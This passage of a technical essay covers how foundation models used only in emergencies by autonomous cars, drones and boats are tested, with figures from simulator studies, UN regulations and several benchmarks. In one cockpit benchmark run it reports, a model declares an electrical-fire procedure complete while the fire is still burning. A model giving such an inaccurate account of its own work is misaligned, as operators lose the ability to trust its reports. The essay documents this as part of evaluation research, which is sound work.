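| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, with other vehicles that react | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, with other vehicles on fixed paths | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Carla Leaderboard, random starting positions | 104 | 25 (24%) |

A raw crash count from any of these methods would make the vehicle look worse than it is. Tests can also overstate how well a vehicle drives. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car approaching a green light can drive through without changing speed, so it passes whether or not it noticed the light.

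Their remedy for unfair tests is to test only in nominal conditions, in which nothing on the vehicle is broken, other road users obey the rules and there are no temporary roadworks. This standard would exclude a driver coming the wrong way down a motorway as unfair, although that is a real emergency. Emergency-only models need a different remedy, because they exist largely for cases in which one of these conditions fails.

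Li and colleagues warn that working out whether a vehicle had any safe response can be as hard as designing an autopilot. It is much easier when the model chooses from a numbered list. The harbour vessel's model has at most 15 paths plus the option to hold position, so engineers can simulate every possible answer to a scene in up to 16 runs. Only scenes where some runs end well and others end badly can distinguish a good choice from a bad one. If every run ends badly, the fault lies with the list or the situation, and if every run ends well, any answer would have passed.

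Engineers can also use the 16 runs to calculate how often random choices would succeed. If 12 of the runs end safely, a model that picks at random will pass 75% of the time, so a score of 80% on such scenes would be poor. The runs also include the fixed fallback, so engineers can compare it with the model under identical conditions.

Many tests can also be near-copies of one another. Adaptive stress testing kept finding much the same crash in Torc's trucks, and a thousand such crashes may provide little more information than one. Grouping scenes, as the Zoox method does, helps reveal this repetition if the groups reflect what the model under test responds to.

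### What has to be realistic

Simulators for conventional braking software mainly need accurate distances, speeds and sensor errors. A model that reads meaning from images needs more.

Simulated emergencies must first look like real ones. Fires in simulators and generated pictures may have bright orange flames, when the only early sign of a real fire is a grey haze over the bonnet. A model could pass every test on simulated fires and still miss a real one. The trigger also raises an alarm when a scene differs from stored experience, and simulated images may differ simply because a computer drew them. Engineers can check for this by running ordinary simulated scenes as well. An alarm rate of 95% on simulated fires is weak evidence if the trigger also sounds for 60% of simulated empty roads. The burning-pad drone's trigger was designed to have a false alarm rate of about 5% on ordinary observations,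 so a much higher rate on ordinary simulated scenes would mean that it was reacting to the drawing style.

The other people in the simulation must also behave as they would near a real emergency. A simulated driver that learned from ordinary motorway traffic may follow the car in front at a steady distance while a lorry burns in the next lane. Real drivers slow down to look or get out to help, and some block the escape route the model was about to choose.

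A simulated emergency has to continue while the model computes its answer, as a real one would. In the concrete test in the table, a vehicle travelling at 40 mph covers 54 of the 80 metres during a three-second wait. It then has 26 metres left and needs about 23 to stop under hard braking. A simulator that pauses until the answer arrives would give the vehicle the full 80 metres and hide how close it came to the fire. The simulation also needs realistic network delays and connection failures.

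Finally, the simulated world has to respond to what the vehicle does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying recorded data to stepping into a video, where traffic carries on regardless of the vehicle's actions. If the vehicle stops short of the fire in such a replay, the recorded cars behind may drive through the vehicle. In *closed-loop* simulation, the cars behind brake or steer round it, and the vehicle has to deal with the result. A vehicle that departs from the recorded route also needs camera images from places where no camera has been. Generative models can supply these images, and in February 2026 Waymo introduced one for driving simulation, the Waymo World Model.

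Waymo now simulates tens of billions of miles, while its vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously on real roads. It describes large-scale closed-loop simulation as the most realistic assessment because it imitates cause and effect, but gives no figure for how closely simulated outcomes match real ones. The mileage shows how much Waymo can test, but not whether its simulated fires are realistic enough.

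### Measuring the gap

Different simulated tests of the same system can give different results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) tested four autopilots in deliberately critical situations and compared the results with their scores on the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark. It found significant discrepancies, which it attributes to differences in how the two methods generate tests and assess risk. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that some collisions in their data were false, partly because the simulated drive had diverged from the recorded one, but they judge the simulator good enough that many of its collisions are of real concern.

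Comparing a simulator with reality requires matched pairs, in which the same emergency occurs in both. Let *d* be the share of emergencies in which the simulator and the road give different verdicts. The real failure probability is then at most

*p*(real) ≤ *p*(simulated) + *d*

If engineers compare 59 pairs and the verdicts agree every time, they can be 95% confident, by the formula for failure-free demands, that *d* is below 5%. Even if the model then handles a million simulated fires without a mistake, they can conclude from this only that it fails on less than 5% of real ones. Reducing that bound to 1% takes 299 matched pairs, and therefore 299 real emergencies, as many as they would need to show a failure rate below 1% without a simulator.

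If 1% of its emergencies are fires, the example fleet will meet about five a year and need more than 11 years to collect 59. Engineers can collect them faster by burning old cars on a test site, but the mix of settings and bystanders won't be representative. They can also look for the causes of disagreement one at a time. To test the effect of appearance, they could show the model a photograph and a simulated image of the same scene and compare the probabilities it gives to each option. Large differences would be a warning even if the model chose the same option both times. Close agreement would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the other drivers in the simulator behaved realistically.

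Under guidance from the University of York, engineers must validate a simulator's fidelity before its results can contribute significantly to a safety argument or justify less road testing. Simulation is good at showing that a vehicle copes with known causes of trouble but is less suited to unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

### When similar models write, take and mark the test

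People cannot inspect tens of billions of simulated miles, so developers use AI to review them. Waymo's "Critic" looks for undesirable driving in simulation and on the road. The company writes that without a good Critic, its driving system risks "grading its own homework". Mobileye's Meteor uses vision-language models to describe footage and diagnose failures, and can then use generative tools to make more examples.

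This becomes a problem if the models share an error. Suppose that an image generator, the vehicle's emergency model and the grader were all trained on pictures in which burning cars have visible flames. The generator draws flames and never the grey haze, the emergency model recognises the flames, and the grader marks its answer correct. If a real photograph of haze is added to the tests, the emergency model may classify it as exhaust fumes, and the grader may mark that correct too.

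A grader that makes the same mistakes as the emergency model can greatly understate the model's failure rate. Suppose the model fails on 50 of 1,000 scenes. A grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's misses a tenth of the failures and reports 45, or 4.5%. A second grader makes the same mistake that caused 30 of the failures, so it misses all 30 and a tenth of the other 20. It reports 18 failures, or 1.8%. Testing more scenes would reduce the random error in this figure but would not correct the undercount.

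Using another company's model as the grader may not help much, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. A conventional simulator is a better solution because its scenario file records that the car is on fire, so the grading software can measure how close the vehicle came to the fire without having to recognise it. A generative world model may not provide this record, because it can leave out part of what the prompt asked for. In that case, people need to check a random sample of the scenes and verdicts, including the passes, because checking only the reported failures would not reveal the 32 failures that the second grader missed.

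### What the UN regulations require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two regulations that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of another treaty, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of those members is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of Regulation No. 26.

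Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

A report of the March 2026 session, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, describes both regulations as depending more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass marks, so neither relies mainly on a fixed set of tests. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. According to UN News, the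 general standard is to drive at least as well as a competent human, without unreasonable risk.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 on testing. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in emphasising these paragraphs. The regulation requires the manufacturer to describe how it identifies and generates scenarios for three types of situation. In *nominal* situations, nothing is wrong. *Critical* situations call for prompt action to avoid a crash or make it less severe. In *failure* situations, a fault such as a broken sensor compromises the system's ability to drive.

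The manufacturer must include scenarios in which the vehicle has to begin a fallback, and must state the methods, metrics and targets it used to judge whether it had reasonably covered the operational design domain and its boundaries. Assessors then consider whether simulation, track tests and road tests together support the safety case. They look for reasonable coverage of foreseeable events, including conditions beyond the domain's boundaries. The quoted paragraphs set no numerical target for coverage, so the judgment depends largely on what assessors accept as reasonable.

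An emergency-only model does not fit neatly into any one of the three types. A burning car 80 metres ahead is a critical situation. If the car is half a mile away and there is time to turn off, the situation may still count as nominal, though the trigger might well call the model. A dropped network connection to the model is arguably a failure.

UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a 10 June proposal that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a reserve model that reads images, the most useful entry would be which emergencies the simulator can portray well enough to test it.

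Monitoring continues after approval. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft regulation requires manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences. These reports should include a model's harmful choices but may leave out missed emergencies that ended without harm, which an operator also needs to count when estimating the failure probability per demand. The 10 June proposal also requires recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If a model took more than seven seconds to answer and a crash followed immediately, the image it judged could fall outside the recording.

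The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes set requirements for the automated driving system as a whole, and none requires separate evidence for a component used only in emergencies. Suppose a manufacturer runs 10,000 scenarios, the system calls the reserve model in 200 of them, and the model fails in 20 of those. The system's failure rate is 0.2%, while the model's is 10%. The rules on critical situations and fallbacks give an assessor good reason to ask for the model's failure rate, but a manufacturer could meet the quoted wording without reporting it.

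Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises several papers from autumn 2026. A British paper points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper proposes examining whether systems that drive with a single AI model need their own requirements, since their decisions are hard to reproduce and explain. A Dutch presentation suggests regulating AI through a company's internal processes, so that updated models would not need new approval. This would be convenient for manufacturers, but a reserve model loses its operating record with each update, and approval is one of the few occasions when someone outside the company could ask for a new record.

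### Three technical standards

Manufacturers also use voluntary standards to build their safety cases. One of these, ISO 34502, sets out a scenario-based method for testing automated vehicles. The method focuses on critical situations that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and derives them from difficulties with perception, the movements of other traffic and vehicle control. It can include a burning car if someone has foreseen that situation.

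ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short, such as when a foundation model mistakes smoke for fog. It calls for developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones, so it addresses the limits of coverage more directly than ISO 34502 does. UL 4600, an American standard whose principal author was Koopman, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists many topics the case must address.

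None of these standards sets a separate evidence threshold for components that act only in emergencies. Under UL 4600, a manufacturer that relies on a reserve model would have to justify that reliance in its safety case. An independent assessor could then object that whole-vehicle results are weak evidence about the model, but the standard does not specify how many emergencies would be enough to test it.

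## Experiments that give a foundation model the emergency decision

Researchers have begun to test foundation models on emergency decisions, although there is no agreed standard of evidence yet. The burning-pad drone uses a system called AESOP (2024), and the harbour vessel uses one called Semantic Lookout (2025). The drone that stores landing spots in advance uses FORTRESS (2025), a successor to AESOP. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on light-aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit.

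A model can fail in an emergency by answering too late, by not recognising the danger, or by recognising it and still doing the wrong thing. So far, models have done better at recognising dangers than at acting on them.

### Making time for a slow answer

AESOP's planner updates its path to the landing pad and its escape paths ten times a second. Let *u*₀(*k*) be the control command *k* steps ahead on the path to the pad, and *uᵢ*(*k*) the command *k* steps ahead on the path to escape *i*. The planner requires that

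*u*₀(0) = *uᵢ*(0) for every escape *i*

so that the drone's very next move suits the escapes as well as the landing. It also requires that

*uᵢ*(*k*) = *uⱼ*(*k*) for every pair of escapes and every step *k* up to *K*

so that the escape paths are identical at first and separate only after *K* steps. *K* is the longest wait for an answer that the design allows. Each escape path must also end at its landing place within *T* steps.

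After an alarm, the drone flies the stretch shared by the routes to its possible landing places while it waits for the model's answer. In the simulation, this stretch lasted 1.5 seconds, and the drone had four seconds in all to reach a landing place. The planner counts down both times during the wait, so any place within reach at the alarm is still within reach when the answer arrives.

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a real danger appeared between one and four seconds after the start. The drone could divert to either of two fields, a roof or a car park. They gave three planners the same alarm and the same kind of model.

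| Planner | What it does while waiting for the answer | Flights that reached the place the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | Flies on towards the pad, and looks for an escape only when the answer arrives | 15% |
| Planner that ignores the delay | Flies on towards the pad, always keeping some escape within reach | 23% |
| AESOP | Keeps the escapes it had at the alarm within reach | 100% |

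The planner that ignored the delay often had an escape available, but not the one the model had picked. In one flight, the model chose a field that was within reach at the alarm. By the time the model answered, the drone had flown out of reach of the field and could reach only the roof and the car park, and it crash-landed.

By the formula for failure-free demands, 500 successes imply a failure rate of at most about 0.6%. This covers only failures to reach the chosen place, and the test didn't check whether the choice was good. All 500 flights also began in the same small area and headed for the same goal, so they are variations on a single trip.

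The guarantee no longer holds if the answer takes longer than *K*. The shared stretch of the escape paths then ends, and whichever path the drone takes may put the other landing places out of reach. If the late answer names one of those places, the drone can't get there. Sinha and colleagues don't settle what the drone should do at the deadline, but suggest that software might choose an escape without the model.

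To set *K* for the real drone, they sent 500 test queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model they used in flight. The answers took 3.1 seconds on average, but a few took much longer. They chose a limit of 4.3 seconds, which 95% of the answers met. No answer was late during the flights, but over many calls on the same network, about one in 20 would be. If every late answer led to a crash, late answers alone would cause crashes in about 5% of emergencies, the same rate as the fixed stop in the earlier worked example.

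A longer limit would reduce the number of late answers, but the drone would have to keep its options available for longer, which usually means flying more slowly. The limit also can't extend past the period the drone plans for. The real drone planned ten seconds ahead, and GPT-4 took nearly twice that on average to answer.

FORTRESS avoids the problem by doing the slow work before the alarm. In the version that Ganai and colleagues ran on a drone, a vision-language model took 5.8 seconds to mark possible landing points, and other models took between 4 and 16 seconds to list possible dangers. After the alarm, a safety check took about 0.01 seconds and path planning took 1.3 seconds.

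In a simulated city, this method found and flew safe routes to a rooftop in more than 90% of cases. It failed when every roof had something unsafe on it. The real drone flew over several rooftops, including one on fire, one under construction and one used as a car park, and landed on a roof garden.

A weakness of preparing in advance is that the model picks landing points before anyone knows what the emergency is. In the simulated city, it marked some points close to people or cars and others in spaces too tight for the drone to enter easily. The design therefore depends on the fast safety check to reject bad suggestions.

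### Recognising the danger

Sinha and colleagues used written descriptions of what an air taxi might see to test small models for AESOP's trigger and larger models for its decisions. They built 18,400 descriptions by combining listed items, such as a flock of birds or a rooftop on fire.

The small models detected unusual scenes better than GPT-4 because they could compare each scene with the aircraft's stored experience, which GPT-4 didn't have. The best of them classified 94% of the descriptions correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with written reasoning.

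The next step was to judge whether an unusual scene called for an escape.

| Model | Dangerous scenes it recognised | Harmless scenes it called dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4 without reasoning | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo without reasoning | 97% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |

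GPT-4 with written reasoning had the best judgement, but it was too slow to use on the real drone. GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning was fast enough, but it missed 18% of the dangers. The evidence for accuracy and the evidence for speed therefore come from different models, though newer models may well combine the two. The test also accepted only two answers, "continue" or "fall back", so it didn't measure whether a model would pick the field or the car park.

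A written description makes the task easier, because the words "rooftop on fire" already identify the hazard. In a driving simulator, Sinha and colleagues had software write the descriptions from camera images. The best small model was right 94% of the time when they corrected the software's mistakes by hand, and 70% of the time when they didn't. One common mistake was to describe an ordinary stop sign as a *picture* of a stop sign, which matters when the anomaly to detect is a stop sign on a billboard. They attributed this partly to the simulator's artificial-looking graphics.

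The trigger's false alarm rate also depended on how familiar the route was. A version that compared images directly raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes when its stored experience included the same roads, and on 57% after those roads were removed. For the best version that compared descriptions, the rate rose from 5% to 19%.

FORTRESS uses similar comparisons to measure how close a particular place is to a named danger, such as "Worker Injury" or "Chemical Spill". If *d* is the distance between two embeddings, the system treats a place as unsafe when

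*d*(place, danger) < Δ

for any danger on its list. The team sets a separate threshold Δ for each danger, using descriptions of places where the robot has operated safely, so that few of those fall inside it. This lets the robot recognise a danger it has no record of meeting, as long as the danger resembles something on the list. A list of about ten was enough for the main tests. When Ganai and colleagues replaced it with the single word "Safe" and measured closeness to that, the results were not much better than guessing.

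They compared this method with asking a language model whether a described scene was safe. The boat and car scenes were synthetic, while the robot data came from a four-legged robot walking around a room under construction. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of a method's accuracy on dangerous scenes and its accuracy on safe scenes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Boat | Car | Robot |
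|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |

FORTRESS has the best score on all three, but with a different embedding model each time, and an engineer has to choose one before the emergency. The embedding model that did best on the boat data scored 73% on the robot data, well below o3-mini and o4-mini. FORTRESS is clearly faster, since those two models needed about three seconds to answer, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain because it depends on the choice of embedding model.

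The averages also don't show which kind of mistake each method makes. On the robot data, FORTRESS with Qwen2 missed 18% of the dangers and rejected only 2% of the safe scenes. When asked instead, o4-mini missed none of the dangers but rejected 30% of the safe scenes. o4-mini's mistakes would be better for a drone with many roofs to choose from, if it had time to wait for the answers, but FORTRESS's might be better for a drone with only one safe roof.

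The harbour-vessel study by Christensen and colleagues tested whether models could recognise hazards in pictures. It used ten scenes for each of four hazards: a diver-down flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and the people in the water were real, but an image generator produced the fires and signs. Each of 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting had to describe the hazard, explain why it mattered and propose an action in words. GPT-5 then graded the responses against human-written answers, giving half the marks for naming the hazard and a quarter each for the explanation and the action.

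GPT-5 with high reasoning scored highest, at 0.87 out of 1, and took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly faster but scored only 0.51. The grader was also GPT-5, so it could favour GPT-5's phrasing, although it was given only the text and not the name of the company whose model had written it.

Failures varied widely by hazard. Christensen and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64% of the answers about diver flags, 30% of those about people in the water, 12% of those about signs and 1% of those about fires. Models mistook the diver flag for a buoy, or noticed a flag without inferring that there were divers below. This is a problem for the design, because the diver flag is a standard example of a hazard that needs a foundation model.

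The two hazards that were easy for the models were also the only two made with an image generator. Generated flames may be easier to detect than real ones. Christensen and colleagues accept that this may have helped, but they think the other hazards were harder mainly because flags and swimmers are small and rare. They also point out that their flag was on a blue buoy, which is unusual. A test with ten real fires would settle the question, but it would be hard to arrange in a harbour.

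### Choosing a path

In the main test, each model had to choose what the boat should do in the same 40 scenes, either follow one of the numbered paths or hold position. For each scene, at least 11 people marked every choice they found acceptable and the one they thought best. A choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it acceptable. Up to three choices per scene could count as best.

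| Method | Delay | Acceptable choice (95% interval) | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 16.1 seconds | 68% (52 to 80) | 48% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.7 seconds | 60% (45 to 74) | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 seconds | 55% (40 to 69) | 43% |
| Always keep to starboard | none | 50% (35 to 65) | 13% |
| Always hold position | none | 45% (31 to 60) | 38% |

The best model made an acceptable choice in 27 scenes, compared with 20 for always keeping to starboard and 18 for always holding position. The intervals overlap, but every method faced the same scenes, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often one method was right where the other was wrong, which the totals don't show. If the model was right in all 20 scenes where keeping to starboard was right, and in seven others, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the model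 was instead right in 12 scenes where the rule was wrong, and wrong in five where the rule was right, a gap that large would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

The 68% score may also overstate how well the model performs. It is the highest of 21 scores on one small set of scenes, and the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. It also comes from asking the model three times and taking the majority answer, while the boat's own software queries it only once. On the other hand, every path led forwards from the boat, so in some scenes the safest move may not have been on the list.

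GPT-5 took about 30 seconds to describe a scene with medium reasoning and about 60 with high, but it chose paths no better than it did with low reasoning. Increasing the time from 7 seconds to 16 produced three more successes in 40 scenes. Choosing models that answer in under ten seconds, as Christensen and colleagues prefer, therefore reduces performance only slightly by this measure.

The vessel also handles late answers better than the drone does, because it holds position if the model misses its deadline. It would make an acceptable choice 68% of the time when the answer was on time and 45% of the time when it was late, so if 5% of answers came late, the average would be about 67%. With a reasonable default, an occasional late answer matters much less than a wrong one.

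For each of the ten fire scenes, people marked where the fire was, and a simulation moved the boat along the chosen path at one knot for a minute. The model's choices took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire. Staying on course took it 4.3 metres closer, and keeping to starboard 2.9 metres closer. Holding position left the distance unchanged.

One scene, in which the boat ended up 19.5 metres further from the fire, accounts for more than half of the total behind the 3.5-metre average. In the worst scene, the boat ended up 0.9 metres closer. The simulation also started timing only when the boat set off, so it left out the 16 seconds that the model spent choosing. The model seldom steered towards the flames, which is encouraging, but the result is weak evidence that the boat would get clear of a real fire in time.

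Finally, the team took the system to sea for five runs with a diver flag. A person raised the alert by hand, so these runs did not test the trigger. The team used GPT-5 with medium reasoning, which had done well on pictures of diver flags. It took about 30 seconds to answer. In one run, it identified the blue-and-white flag on a buoy to starboard and chose a path up the middle of the channel, to the left of the buoy. The boat followed the path until an operator took over with the joystick and brought it to the dock.

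The runs showed that the parts work together on a real boat. They provide little evidence of how the system performs at speed, because the design assumes that the boat starts from rest. A vessel travelling at five knots would cover 77 metres in 30 seconds. The operators had trouble reading dense text while taking over, and wanted the display to show at all times whether they or the software had control.

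### Completing a procedure

Some emergencies need a dozen correct steps rather than a single choice of path. Yuan and colleagues created 73 tasks from the emergency procedures in the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The tasks cover 12 kinds of emergency, such as engine failures, electrical fires and landing gear that won't come down.

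In each task, an imaginary captain flies the aircraft while the model reads the instruments and works the switches. The simulated cockpit allows dangerous actions and records them without warning the model. A run succeeds only if everything the task requires is in place at the end and the model broke none of the task's safety rules along the way. Putting a switch back later doesn't cancel a violation. Each of the 12 models attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. The models received no handbook or checklist and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

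| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded all three times | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (best open-weight model) | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (lowest score) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol completed 53.4% of the tasks three times in a row. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, its 72.6% success rate per attempt would have produced a figure of about 38% (0.726 cubed), so its failures tended to fall on the same tasks. Still, across all the models, 31% of model-task pairs had at least one success and at least one failure.

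A run can count as failed without a crash. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved all the critical goals but left some other step undone. GPT-5.6-sol achieved every critical goal in at least 213 of its 219 runs and broke a safety rule in six. Its failure rate is 27% if every unfinished step counts, but at most 5.5% if only missed critical goals and safety violations count. Anyone who quotes a failure probability from this benchmark has to choose between these definitions.

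Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models whose reasoning they could see. In 54% of them, the model left out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, without giving a reason. In 39%, it gave a reason for departing from the handbook. (A run could show both problems.)

One run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro on an electrical fire shows how a small mistake can grow. The first step of the procedure is to switch off the standby battery, but the model decided to leave it on, so the fire never went out. The model then checked the warning panel five times and saw the fire warning each time, but reasoned that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things". It opened the cabin vents, turned the main power back on and declared the procedure complete while the fire was still burning.

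Some wrong reasons were common to several models. The Piper's handbook says to open the cowl flap, which controls airflow through the engine compartment, during an engine fire. Three of the four models closed it, for the plausible reason that this would starve the fire of oxygen. Shared reasons like this turned up in four of the 12 kinds of emergency, and stronger models had less of an advantage there. Among the 12 models, each ten-point rise in overall score went with a rise of about four points on those tasks and 12 points on the rest. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the tasks with shared wrong reasons, compared with 80% on other tasks that weaker models had found equally hard. A second model checking the first would be quite likely to agree that the flap should be closed.

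An operator would presumably give the model a handbook, which would correct the mistake about the flap and perhaps many others. Without one, the model faces harder conditions in the benchmark than it would in a well-designed system. But a handbook helps only with emergencies that someone has foreseen, and designers want a reserve model mainly for unforeseen ones. In those, the model can rely only on the general knowledge that led it to close the flap.

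The benchmark is also easier than real flying, because the simulated aircraft changes only when the model acts. A fire doesn't spread while the model generates a response. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13 rounds of decisions per run. If each round took the 16 seconds that GPT-5 needed for one harbour scene, the average run would last about three and a half minutes.

### Recognising a danger without acting on it

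In the harbour study, the best score for describing a scene was 0.87 and the best score for choosing a path was 68%. These scores aren't directly comparable because a description could earn partial credit, while a path was either acceptable or not. A fairer comparison uses only the marks for the action that each model proposed in words, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.88 for the five leading models. These models usually proposed keeping the boat clear of the hazard, but were worse at picking the numbered line that would do so.

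The cockpit results show a gap between knowledge and action similar to that in *SayDo*, where models had usually flagged a hazard before acting unsafely. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of their models a multiple-choice test of 1,200 aviation questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the larger Qwen3.5 model scored about the same, but DeepSeek succeeded in 46% of its cockpit runs and Qwen in 19%. When GPT-5.6-sol left out a required step, it had nearly always completed that step in another attempt at the same task.

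A model can also choose an acceptable path without recognising the hazard. A model that recognised nothing and always held position would have chosen acceptably in 45% of the harbour scenes. Some of the worst descriptions also came with sensible general advice, such as slowing down. An acceptable path therefore doesn't prove that the model saw the diver, and a model that missed the diver may choose badly in a scene where the safe choice is less obvious.

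Engineers need to measure the two abilities separately because a failure in each needs a different fix. If the model can't detect the flag, it needs a better camera or more training on flags. If it detects the flag but picks the wrong path, it may be better to have other software choose the path. FORTRESS does this by using models to name the dangers and a conventional planner to find the route. On the harbour vessel, the model could mark where a fire is, and simple software could choose the path leading furthest from it. This works less well for a sign, because the right response depends on what the sign forbids.

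### What samples of this size can rule out

Researchers wrote the emergencies in all of these tests, though Yuan and colleagues worked from the manufacturers' handbooks. The table's last column shows what each test could have established with a perfect score, calculated with the formula for failure-free demands.

| Test | Emergencies | What counted as correct | Failure rate that a perfect score would rule out |
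|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, simulated flights | 500 versions of one trip | Reaching the place the model chose | above 0.6% |
| Sinha and colleagues, real flights | 3 situations | A sensible decision by the model | above 63% |
| Ganai and colleagues, danger checks | Number of scenes not reported | Matching the team's label of safe or unsafe | cannot be calculated |
| Christensen and colleagues, harbour scenes | 40 | A choice that 60% of people accepted | above 7% |
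| Christensen and colleagues, sea runs | 5 | The whole system working | above 45% |
| Yuan and colleagues, cockpit tasks | 73, of 12 kinds | Every goal met and no safety rule broken | above 4% |

The 4% figure for the cockpit is calculated as if each task were a separate emergency, but many are close variations on one another. If the 12 kinds are counted instead, a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above 22%. Repeating each task three times shows how consistent a model is but doesn't add new emergencies.

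The actual scores were far from perfect, and it takes far fewer trials to show that a failure rate is high than to show that it is low. In the harbour test, the interval for the best model's rate of unacceptable choices runs from 20% to 48%. For GPT-5.6-sol, treating each task as one observation gives a failure rate of roughly 19% to 39% under the strict scoring. Forty scenes are therefore enough to show that the harbour model's failure rate was well above 1% by the standard of the test. A later model that got all 40 right would still need about 260 more scenes without a failure to show that it had reached 1%.

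None of these figures directly gives the failure probability per demand. The share of people who accept a path doesn't measure whether it would hurt anyone, since most may reject a harmless path and 60% may accept one that passes over a diver. The researchers also chose the mix of emergencies, which affects the scores. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in every run of an engine fire in the Cessna but in only one of its 12 runs of an engine fire in the Piper. Its overall score falls from 72.6% to 65.6% if each kind of emergency counts equally, and neither weighting reflects how often these emergencies happen to real aircraft.

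Most of the tests also begin after someone or something has noticed the emergency. The harbour scenes all contain a hazard, a person raised the alert at sea, FORTRESS assumes that a working monitor is already in place, and the cockpit tasks start with the fault under way. Only the AESOP drone had to detect the emergency itself. For its real flights, Sinha and colleagues set the trigger to catch at least 90% of the anomalies in their calibration data, which allowed it to miss up to one in ten of them.

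## Experiments on when to call the model

On a working vehicle, the model receives nothing until the trigger detects a problem. The trigger can fail to call the model when there is a demand (a *missed emergency*) or call it when there is none (a *false alarm*).

The trigger also determines which emergencies reach the model, and so affects the model's record. Suppose 80 of 100 car fires have visible flames and 20 show only a grey haze. The model responds badly to 1% of the fires with flames and 30% of those with haze, and any fire the trigger misses ends badly.

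| Trigger | Calls | Bad answers | Missed fires | Model's failure rate per call | Failure probability per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects only flames | 80 | 0.8 | 20 | 1% | 20.8% |
| Detects flames and haze | 100 | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The better trigger makes the model look nearly seven times worse, although only a third as many fires end badly.

### Why most alarms are false

The example fleet has one emergency every 100,000 miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is one every 12 million seconds of driving, or 1.2 million ten-second stretches. Suppose a detector checks each stretch once and is right 99% of the time, both in emergencies and in ordinary driving. It will almost certainly catch the emergency, but it will also raise about 12,000 false alarms, or one every 17 minutes.

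In general, if a fraction *b* of stretches contain an emergency, and the detector raises an alarm in a fraction *s* of those and a fraction *a* of the others, then the share of alarms that are real is

*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*a*]

When *b* is tiny, this share is tiny too unless *a* is about as small as *b*.

Real detectors can do much worse than 99%. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) built one from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Their detector compares each camera frame with phrases for seven kinds of hazard, a general phrase for any hazard, and phrases for normal driving. The strictest version raises an alarm only if the general phrase and at least one specific hazard phrase both score highly. It raised an alarm in 92% of the clips that contained a hazard, and raised no alarm in 70% of the normal clips. The table treats each clip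 as one stretch of driving.

| Stretches that contain an emergency | Real alarms, detector that is right 99% of the time | Real alarms, detector by Greer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
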